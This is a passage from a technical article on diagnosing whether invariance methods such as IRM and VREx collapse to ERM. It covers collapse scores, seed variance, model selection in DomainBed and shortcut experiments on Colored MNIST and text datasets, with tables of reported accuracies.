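The score is 0 for a model that matches the reference and 1 for a model that matches ERM. The same formula works for training accuracy, where the numerator and denominator are normally both negative for a model that uses colour, so ERM again scores 1.

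The table shows scores calculated from the Colored MNIST accuracies of Krueger and colleagues, with the greyscale network as the reference. Risk interpolation is another name for GroupDRO. The last row is for a model that always gives the same answer.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risk interpolation | 88.9% | 22.3% | 1.11 | 0.91 |
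| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | −0.19 | 0.11 |
| VREx | 71.5% | 68.7% | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Greyscale network | 73.5% | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | −1.69 | 0.41 |

IRM lost 11% of the gap and VREx 8%, so neither collapsed here. Risk interpolation lost 91%, which is close to a full collapse. The settings for the invariance methods were tuned on the test set, so their percentages reflect favourable conditions. A user without access to the test environment should expect higher percentages.

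The training score is necessary because a constant answer has a test score of 0.41, which could pass for partial success. The constant answer's training score of −1.69 shows that it has lost the invariant feature too. IRM and VREx have slightly negative training scores, which means they did a little worse than the greyscale network on the training data.

The score can use losses instead of accuracies, but this makes it sensitive to ERM's confidence. For example, an invariance run with an OOD loss of 1.38 would score 0.71 against a colour-only ERM model with an OOD loss of 1.72, but only 0.21 against an ERM model that has memorised its training data and has an OOD loss of 4.51. Using accuracies avoids this problem but misses failures that affect only confidence, such as the wrong predictor that IRMv1 can select in the two-bit problem.

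In a plot of the test score at each step, a return to ERM is easy to see as a rise from near 0 towards 1. The score becomes unreliable when ERM and the reference have similar accuracies, because small random differences are then divided by a small number.

### Changing one factor at a time

The curves narrow down the possible causes of a collapse, and a few extra runs can test those that remain. Each run should change one factor and keep the seeds and all other settings the same.

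A penalty weight that is too small can explain why a run never leaves the ERM solution. Among the ideal predictors in the reference table, the one that uses shape alone has a lower objective than the ERM solution only if β is above about 89 for VREx, or λ is above about 62 for IRMv1. Multiplying the weight by ten tests this explanation. If the training losses move closer together and the OOD loss falls, the weight was too small. If the losses go to 0.693, the new weight is too large or takes effect too early. The original λ of 91,257 is more than 1,400 times the IRMv1 threshold, so a collapse at that setting probably has another cause.

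The timing of the rise needs a separate test, since it can change the result as much as the weight does. In experiments by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, too much pretraining lowered the final accuracy of some methods by more than 20%. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* found that IRMv1 depends on both settings, so a test that raises the weight but keeps a bad starting time can miss a weight that would have worked.

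The run must also be long enough. Wang and colleagues derive how long a small deviation from the final solution takes to shrink to a tenth of its size under plain gradient descent:

number of steps = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − ηκ),

where η is the learning rate and κ is the smallest curvature of the objective at the solution. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, this takes 229 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, it takes about 23,000. The curvature becomes small near a setting at which a feature is about to enter or leave the model. Close to such a setting, a curve can look flat while the model is still changing. Optimisers such as Adam behave differently, so the formula shows only how large the delay can be.

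If the training loss is below 0.35 and the validation loss is much higher, the network is probably memorising the training data, and a smaller network or more data should help. The training loss should then rise, the penalty should become measurable again, and the OOD loss should fall. Accuracy followed this pattern in Lin and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 to 50,000 images. If the training and validation curves already agree, memorisation is not the likely cause, and a smaller network may only find it harder to learn shape.

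Changing the environments is informative only if colour's average reliability stays fixed, because otherwise ERM's solution changes too. Choe and colleagues ran this test on Colored MNIST, keeping the average share of wrong colours at 20% and varying the difference between the two environments, with ten trials at each value. IRMv1 did better than ERM as soon as the environments differed at all, and it beat chance once the difference reached five percentage points. Its accuracy kept rising as the difference grew and came close to the greyscale network's 70.6%.

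The reference levels of the penalty may explain this. For a colour-only predictor with 80% confidence, the IRMv1 penalty per environment is 0.0012 when the environments differ by five points and 0.019 when they differ by 20. If widening the difference stops a run from collapsing, the original environments gave too weak a signal for the chosen settings. In text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM could still reject shortcuts when the environments differed only a little.

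Sometimes the supposedly invariant feature also changes between environments. Choe and colleagues tested this by giving the two environments different amounts of label noise, with an average of 25%, while keeping the colour error rates at 10% and 20%.

With the same label noise in both environments, IRMv1 was 66.2% accurate on the test data. When the label noise differed by five points, accuracy was 70.4%. When it differed by ten points, as much as the colour error rates did, accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences, accuracy gradually approached ERM's. IRMv1 seems to favour whichever feature varies less, so these runs can end up near ERM even though the penalty is working as designed.

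Unequal label noise also changes the reference levels. If 20% of the labels are wrong in one environment and 30% in the other, a shape-only predictor with 75% confidence has losses of 0.507 and 0.617. A gap between the training losses would therefore not prove that the model uses colour.

A control run can show whether a model uses shape. Xie and colleagues repeated their Colored MNIST experiments with 50% label noise, which makes shape useless while colour still predicts the label. Any difference from the normal run shows what the model gained from shape. For IRM and VREx, accuracy clearly differed between the two runs. A collapsed model that relies only on colour would have about the same curves in both, with a loss of 0.423 in training and 1.72 at test.

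### How much seeds vary

A single pair of runs can suggest the wrong cause if results vary between seeds. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues reported a spread in test accuracy of 0.6 percentage points for ERM, 0.9 for VREx and 2.5 for IRM. These spreads are small compared with the 56-point gap between ERM and the greyscale network, so a few seeds are enough to recognise a full collapse.

A larger penalty weight can increase the spread. Xie and colleagues ran each setting on PACS ten times. The table shows the results when photographs were left out of training, with standard deviations in brackets.

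| Penalty weight | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% (0.8) | 94.1% (0.6) |
| 10 | 88.5% (3.9) | 94.0% (1.2) |
| 100 | 75.4% (11.5) | 92.9% (1.5) |

At a weight of 100, two IRM runs that differed only in their seed could easily end up 20 points apart, so comparing two weights with one seed each would be meaningless there.

The problem is worse on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained on three hospitals and tested on another, using five seeds. Accuracy was 66.6% for ERM, 68.6% for IRMv1 and 69.1% for VREx, with standard deviations of 9.8, 6.8 and 8.1 points, and they describe the differences as not significant. If the runs are independent, each method would need about 140 seeds for the two-point difference between ERM and IRMv1 to equal twice its standard error. Accuracy also changed erratically with the penalty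 weight, so changing the weight alone would reveal little about the cause.

Their remedy, Bonsai, makes such comparisons easier. It trains a network in rounds, each of which puts more weight on examples that the features from earlier rounds handle poorly. A final network then learns to reproduce the predictions from all the rounds, which gives it a wider set of features. With two rounds and the features frozen, ERM reached 78.2% on Camelyon17 and IRMv1 reached 78.0%, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.1 points. With this spread, about a dozen seeds would be enough to detect a two-point difference. The penalty had no visible benefit on these features, but it still made a large difference on Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 reached 69.9% and ERM 35.6%.

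Using the same seeds for the invariance and ERM runs can reduce the number of seeds needed, because part of the random variation may affect both runs equally. The useful quantity is then the difference within each pair rather than between the two averages.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a collapse that affects only some of them. If three of five runs reach 67% on Colored MNIST and two fall to 17%, the average is 47%, which looks like the score of a constant predictor even though no run behaved like one. Plotting each seed separately shows the two groups.

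## If an invariance method only matches ERM on a benchmark, has it collapsed?

A method that only matches ERM has not necessarily collapsed. Two models can have the same average accuracy even if only one relies on spurious features. A tie may mean that the penalty had no effect, but it can also occur because the researchers selected the wrong run, the benchmark's shifts do not harm ERM, or pretraining had already given both models good features.

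### The DomainBed result

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Its software, DomainBed, gave every method the same networks, the same data augmentation and 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment. The paper repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method's average accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than one percentage point under any of the paper's model-selection methods.

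VREx was not among the nine methods. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues ran it on four of the datasets and took the other scores from DomainBed:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Recent comparisons have found similar results. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on using phone sensors to recognise activities such as walking. They tested twelve alternatives to the ERM objective, which rarely beat it consistently, while changes to the network's architecture gave clearer gains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as motivation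 for its own benchmark.

A method described as "no better than ERM" can also perform very differently from it. In the WILDS results of *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, ERM was 29.9% accurate on RxRx1, a dataset of cell images, while IRMv1 reached 8.2% and VREx 7.5%. A collapsed run would have matched ERM, so these penalties were affecting training and lowering accuracy. On CivilComments, both methods beat ERM's worst-group accuracy of 56.0% by about nine or ten points.

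### What an average of 52% hides

A score of 52% on Colored MNIST is an average of three very different tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model is guessing. DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn and trains on the other two. The table shows Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results when they selected models on validation data from the training environments.

| Colour matches label in test | Colour matches label in training | Average in training | ERM | IRM |
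|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 45% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 50% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 85% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

In the first two rows, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour predicts almost nothing on average and ERM learns shape. Both methods come close to the 73% that a greyscale network scores, so their tie is a success. In the last row, both do as badly as a model that uses only colour, and the selected IRM models had collapsed. If VREx's other two scores were close to ERM's, its average of 52.1% implies that it also scored about 10% on the reversed environment.

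*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much such scores depend on the choice of environments. Adding another environment with the usual colours left the baselines' worst accuracy far below their median, while adding one with mostly reversed colours brought the two much closer together.

### Three ways to select a model

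A search produces many candidate models, and someone has to choose one without knowing the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to do this.

**In-distribution validation** holds out part of each training environment, 20% in DomainBed, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out examples. It uses no information from the test environment, but it relies on the test data resembling the training data. On Colored MNIST with the usual two training environments, a colour-only model can get 85% on this validation data and a shape-only model 75%. If 19 of 20 runs learned shape and one collapsed, this method would choose the collapsed run.

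**Leaving one environment out** means training a model with the same settings once for each training environment, excluding that environment and testing on it. The settings with the best average accuracy are then used to train a final model on all the training environments. This method also leaks nothing about the test environment, although the winning score is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on a new environment. It assumes that the training and test environments come from the same distribution of environments.

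**Test-environment validation** chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. To limit access to the test data, they allowed each method 20 queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and used only the final checkpoint. Choosing one of 20 models conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, but one bit is enough to indicate that colour has reversed.

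The choice makes an enormous difference on the reversed environment:

| Selection method | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leaving one environment out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Test-environment validation | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM's 55-point gain comes from the same search over 20 settings. The search had therefore found models that relied much less on colour, but in-distribution validation had rejected them. The same leak raised ERM's accuracy by 20 points, so a fair comparison must use the same selection method for both.

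On DomainBed's other six datasets, IRM averaged 68.9% and ERM 70.7% even with test-environment validation, so model selection does not explain why IRM did no better than ERM there. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where IRM was 5.6 points behind.

Other methods may lose more from poor selection. For the most complex combinations of methods in Napoli and Borin's experiments, validation on the training environments recovered only 53% of the gain from choosing checkpoints on the target data when the shift was between datasets, and 26% when it was between positions on the body. The positions were also easier to distinguish using the sensor data than the datasets were, so in-distribution validation may be least reliable when the shift is largest.

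### Why two training environments are too few

Leaving one environment out cannot be used to tune an invariance penalty if there are only two training environments. Each trial run then has a single environment, and the VREx objective becomes:

R₁ + β·Var(R₁) = R₁,

because the variance of one number is zero. The full IRM constraint has no effect either, since minimising the loss already satisfies it. IRMv1 still has a penalty term, but this is zero at the ERM solution, since scaling the outputs cannot reduce a loss that is already at its minimum. Each trial is effectively an ERM run, whatever the value of λ or β. Its score can help choose a learning rate but provides no useful information about the penalty weight.

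On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in both of the usual training environments, so holding one out for validation would select a model that uses colour even if some trial runs learned shape.

The opposite problem arises when the reversed environment is one of the two used for training. A model trained where colour matches the label 80% of the time learns to follow colour, and gets about 10% on the reversed environment. A model trained on the reversed environment learns the opposite rule, and gets about 20% on the 80% environment. These scores average 15%, far below the 50% that a constant answer would get, so this procedure favours settings under which the network learns almost nothing. That probably explains why, with this procedure, ERM and IRM scored only 46% to 50% on the two ordinary environments instead of about 73%.

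These failures distort DomainBed's overall comparison of selection methods. ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets with in-distribution validation and 63.8% with leave-one-environment-out validation, and Colored MNIST accounts for almost four fifths of the difference. With three training environments, as on PACS, holding one out leaves two, so the penalty can still work. The comparison is then more informative, but each hyperparameter setting needs three runs.

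### Selecting by the penalty

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes PAIR-s, a model selection rule that uses the invariance penalties in place of OOD accuracy and needs no data from the test environment. PAIR-s weights the average loss and each penalty by a preference, as the PAIR optimiser does, and selects the model whose weighted values are closest to equal. The user can base the preferences on the values logged during training.

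The paper reports improvements of up to 10% in the accuracy of the worst environment across Colored MNIST, PACS and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs. Its table contains larger gains on Colored MNIST, where the alternative was in-distribution validation:

| Method and selection rule | Colour 90% right | Colour 80% right | Colour 10% right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, validation accuracy | 72.3% | 72.6% | 9.9% | 51.6% |
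| IRMv1, PAIR-s | 67.4% | 64.8% | 24.2% | 52.1% |
| Fishr, validation accuracy | 72.2% | 73.1% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
| Fishr, PAIR-s | 69.1% | 70.9% | 22.6% | 54.2% |

The rule raised IRMv1's worst accuracy by 14.3 points to 24.2%, which is still well below chance. Accuracy fell in the other two environments, so the average barely changed. IRMv1's worst accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on PACS and 1.4 on Terra Incognita.

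PAIR-s can help only if a lower penalty indicates less reliance on spurious features. A network that has memorised its training data has a small penalty and a small loss, so PAIR-s could select it even if it relies on spurious features.

### Shifts that do not harm ERM

ERM fails badly only if a correlation it relies on breaks in the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to the labels. This resembles covariate shift, under which ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution. Their data augmentation may also have helped ERM, because it randomly changed colours and turned 10% of images grey, which discourages any model from relying on colour.

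Plotting in-distribution accuracy against OOD accuracy for many models can help show whether a benchmark tests for spurious correlations. On reversed Colored MNIST, the relationship is negative, because models that use colour do better in distribution and worse out of distribution. On many popular benchmarks it is positive, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that such benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test, and that ERM does well on them for this reason. If so, these benchmarks also make in-distribution validation look like a better way to select models than it is, because the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy usually has the highest OOD accuracy too.

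A benchmark's average accuracy may hide harmful shifts. Suppose the background is misleading in 20% of test images. An ERM model that gets 40% of those images and 95% of the rest right would average 84%, and so would an invariant model that gets 80% and 85% right. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such groups in widely used benchmarks with a gradient-based method called OODSelect. It found coherent subsets of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy no longer reliably have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, so the pattern known as "accuracy on the line" does not hold.

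### Features from pretraining

Most current benchmark experiments start from pretrained networks, which may already represent the invariant features well. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compares ordinary ERM with a version that also receives information about each image's domain. On PACS, the version with domain information usually did better, but its advantage became marginal with the largest CLIP and DINOv2 models. Their accuracy was close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, so the small advantage does not show that larger models ignore spurious features. The method also has no invariance penalty, so the result is only indirect evidence about IRM and VREx.

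Pretraining may also have included the test environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on web images after separating natural photographs from renditions such as drawings. Models trained on only one of these domains generalised about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection. Pretraining on web images may therefore have included sketches, even if researchers keep the sketch environment out of fine-tuning. In that case, ERM's success on sketches would not show that ERM can generalise to new domains.

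In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. The earlier results with a frozen language model show that pretrained features do not stop ERM from using a strong shortcut.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation for a tie predicts a different result in further tests:

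| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The penalty had no effect | No setting beats its matched ERM run when a known spurious correlation reverses, even with test-environment validation |
| Selection rejected the good models | The methods separate with test-environment validation but tie with in-distribution validation |
| The shift does not harm ERM | ERM does about as well as a model trained without the spurious feature, including on examples where that feature is misleading |
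| Pretraining covered the test environment | ERM's accuracy falls when the pretraining data excludes that kind of image |

The explanations can also occur together. On reversed Colored MNIST, the IRM models that DomainBed selected had collapsed, because its selection method favored collapsed models. The third test is harder to apply to photographs because researchers often cannot identify or remove the spurious feature.

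Another option is to estimate how badly a classifier could do in a new environment, given assumptions about which parts of the data can change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) does this for Colored MNIST and reports a worst-case risk of about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for GroupDRO and 0.65 for IRM. IRM had therefore not collapsed to ERM, but if the risk is an error rate, IRM could still do worse than guessing.

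### Robustness to label noise

Some experiments show a clear advantage for invariance methods. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studies the effect of wrong training labels, using a linear model with enough irrelevant features to memorise any example that the useful features misclassify. Memorising an example requires larger weights, and gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights.

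Suppose that shape always matches the true label and colour matches it 85% of the time. With 1,000 correctly labelled examples, a shape-based model has nothing to memorise, while a colour-based model must memorise 150. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, the numbers become 250 and 325. The shape-based model's advantage falls from 150 examples to 75. In general, the advantage is:

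n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

where n is the number of examples, γ is how often colour matches the true label and η is the share of flipped labels. If shape also requires larger weights than colour, noise can make the colour-based model the smaller of the two. More data increases the advantage of shape again.

IRMv1 can resist memorisation because its penalty changes the direction of some updates. Consider a single example with label 1, a model output φ and a predicted probability σ. The IRMv1 gradient equals the ERM gradient multiplied by:

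1 + 2λφ(1 − σ)(φσ − 1).

With λ at 100, this factor is negative for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, so each update there lowers the output instead of making the model more confident. Above 1.26 the factor is positive again, and the model can continue to memorise. The penalty is therefore a barrier that training can cross, consistent with the earlier finding that the penalty vanishes in networks that fit every example. The formula treats one example as a whole environment, but real training averages the gradients of many examples before squaring, so the effect on any one of them is weaker.

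Qiao and Low tested the prediction on Colored MNIST with small convolutional networks, selecting models with a small validation set from the test environment. ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise, but IRM and VREx did much better as the noise increased. In a longer run of 20,000 steps with 25% noise, ERM memorised the wrong labels, while strongly penalised IRM and VREx networks mostly did not. This resistance to memorisation depends on the setting, since Lin and colleagues' networks did memorise under IRMv1 when trained on only 10,000 images without weight decay.

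The advantage did not carry over to real images. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ are versions of two standard datasets that Qiao and Low divided into two environments, one with twice as many examples from the rare groups as the other. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Added label noise | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 0% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds+ | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
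| CelebA+ | 0% | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| CelebA+ | 10% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |

VREx beat ERM in three of the four rows, and IRM beat ERM in one. On four other image datasets with added noise, including PACS and VLCS, both methods rarely matched ERM.

Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn than the invariant one. In CelebA, recognising a person's gender could be harder than recognising blond hair. Finally, the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than two percentage points between the two environments, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. If a model used only the spurious feature, the variance of its error rates would be less than a twenty-fifth as large, so VREx would have very little signal. Larger differences might help, although Zheng and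 Teng argue that they help ERM too.

### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments avoid most of these problems because the team controlled the shortcut and reversed it completely in the test data. They created the shortcut in three ways. For a *label-generated* shortcut, they inserted a word according to the label. In *confounding*, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. In *selection bias*, they kept more of the texts in which an existing feature agrees with the label, without inserting anything.

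Each of the three datasets has about 87,000 to 128,000 texts, of which 80% are used for training, split equally between two environments. The table shows accuracy on the reversed data, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Shortcut | Amazon reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
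| Selection bias | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

ERM was more accurate in all nine cases on data like the training data, so anyone choosing between the two by in-distribution validation would have picked ERM every time. The damage also varied in the table. Under selection bias, ERM still got 75.6% of news topics right even though the shortcut was always misleading.

Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM kept its advantage as they added label noise, which agrees with Qiao and Low's results on Colored MNIST. IRM also had an advantage in their experiments on biographies, where the link between gender and profession occurs naturally. Gender matched the typical profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the reversed data was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. IRM's gain was 43.9 points for the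 five most similar pairs and 26.9 for the five least similar, mainly because ERM did better when the professions were easy to distinguish without gender.

These conditions favour IRM. The researchers knew the shortcut, built environments in which its strength varied, and trained only a linear layer. The results show that the penalty can work, but they don't show that it would work with environments not designed for it.

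Their experiment with actors' names inserted into film reviews shows why a tie in overall accuracy needs further checking. With λ at 10, IRM's overall accuracy was 74.5%, almost the same as ERM's 73.9%. Misleading names lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points compared with unmodified reviews, and IRM's by 14.6, so this model was still mostly like ERM. With λ at 100, the drop was only 4.9 points, but overall accuracy was the lowest of the three, so ranking by overall accuracy alone would put the model least affected by the names last.
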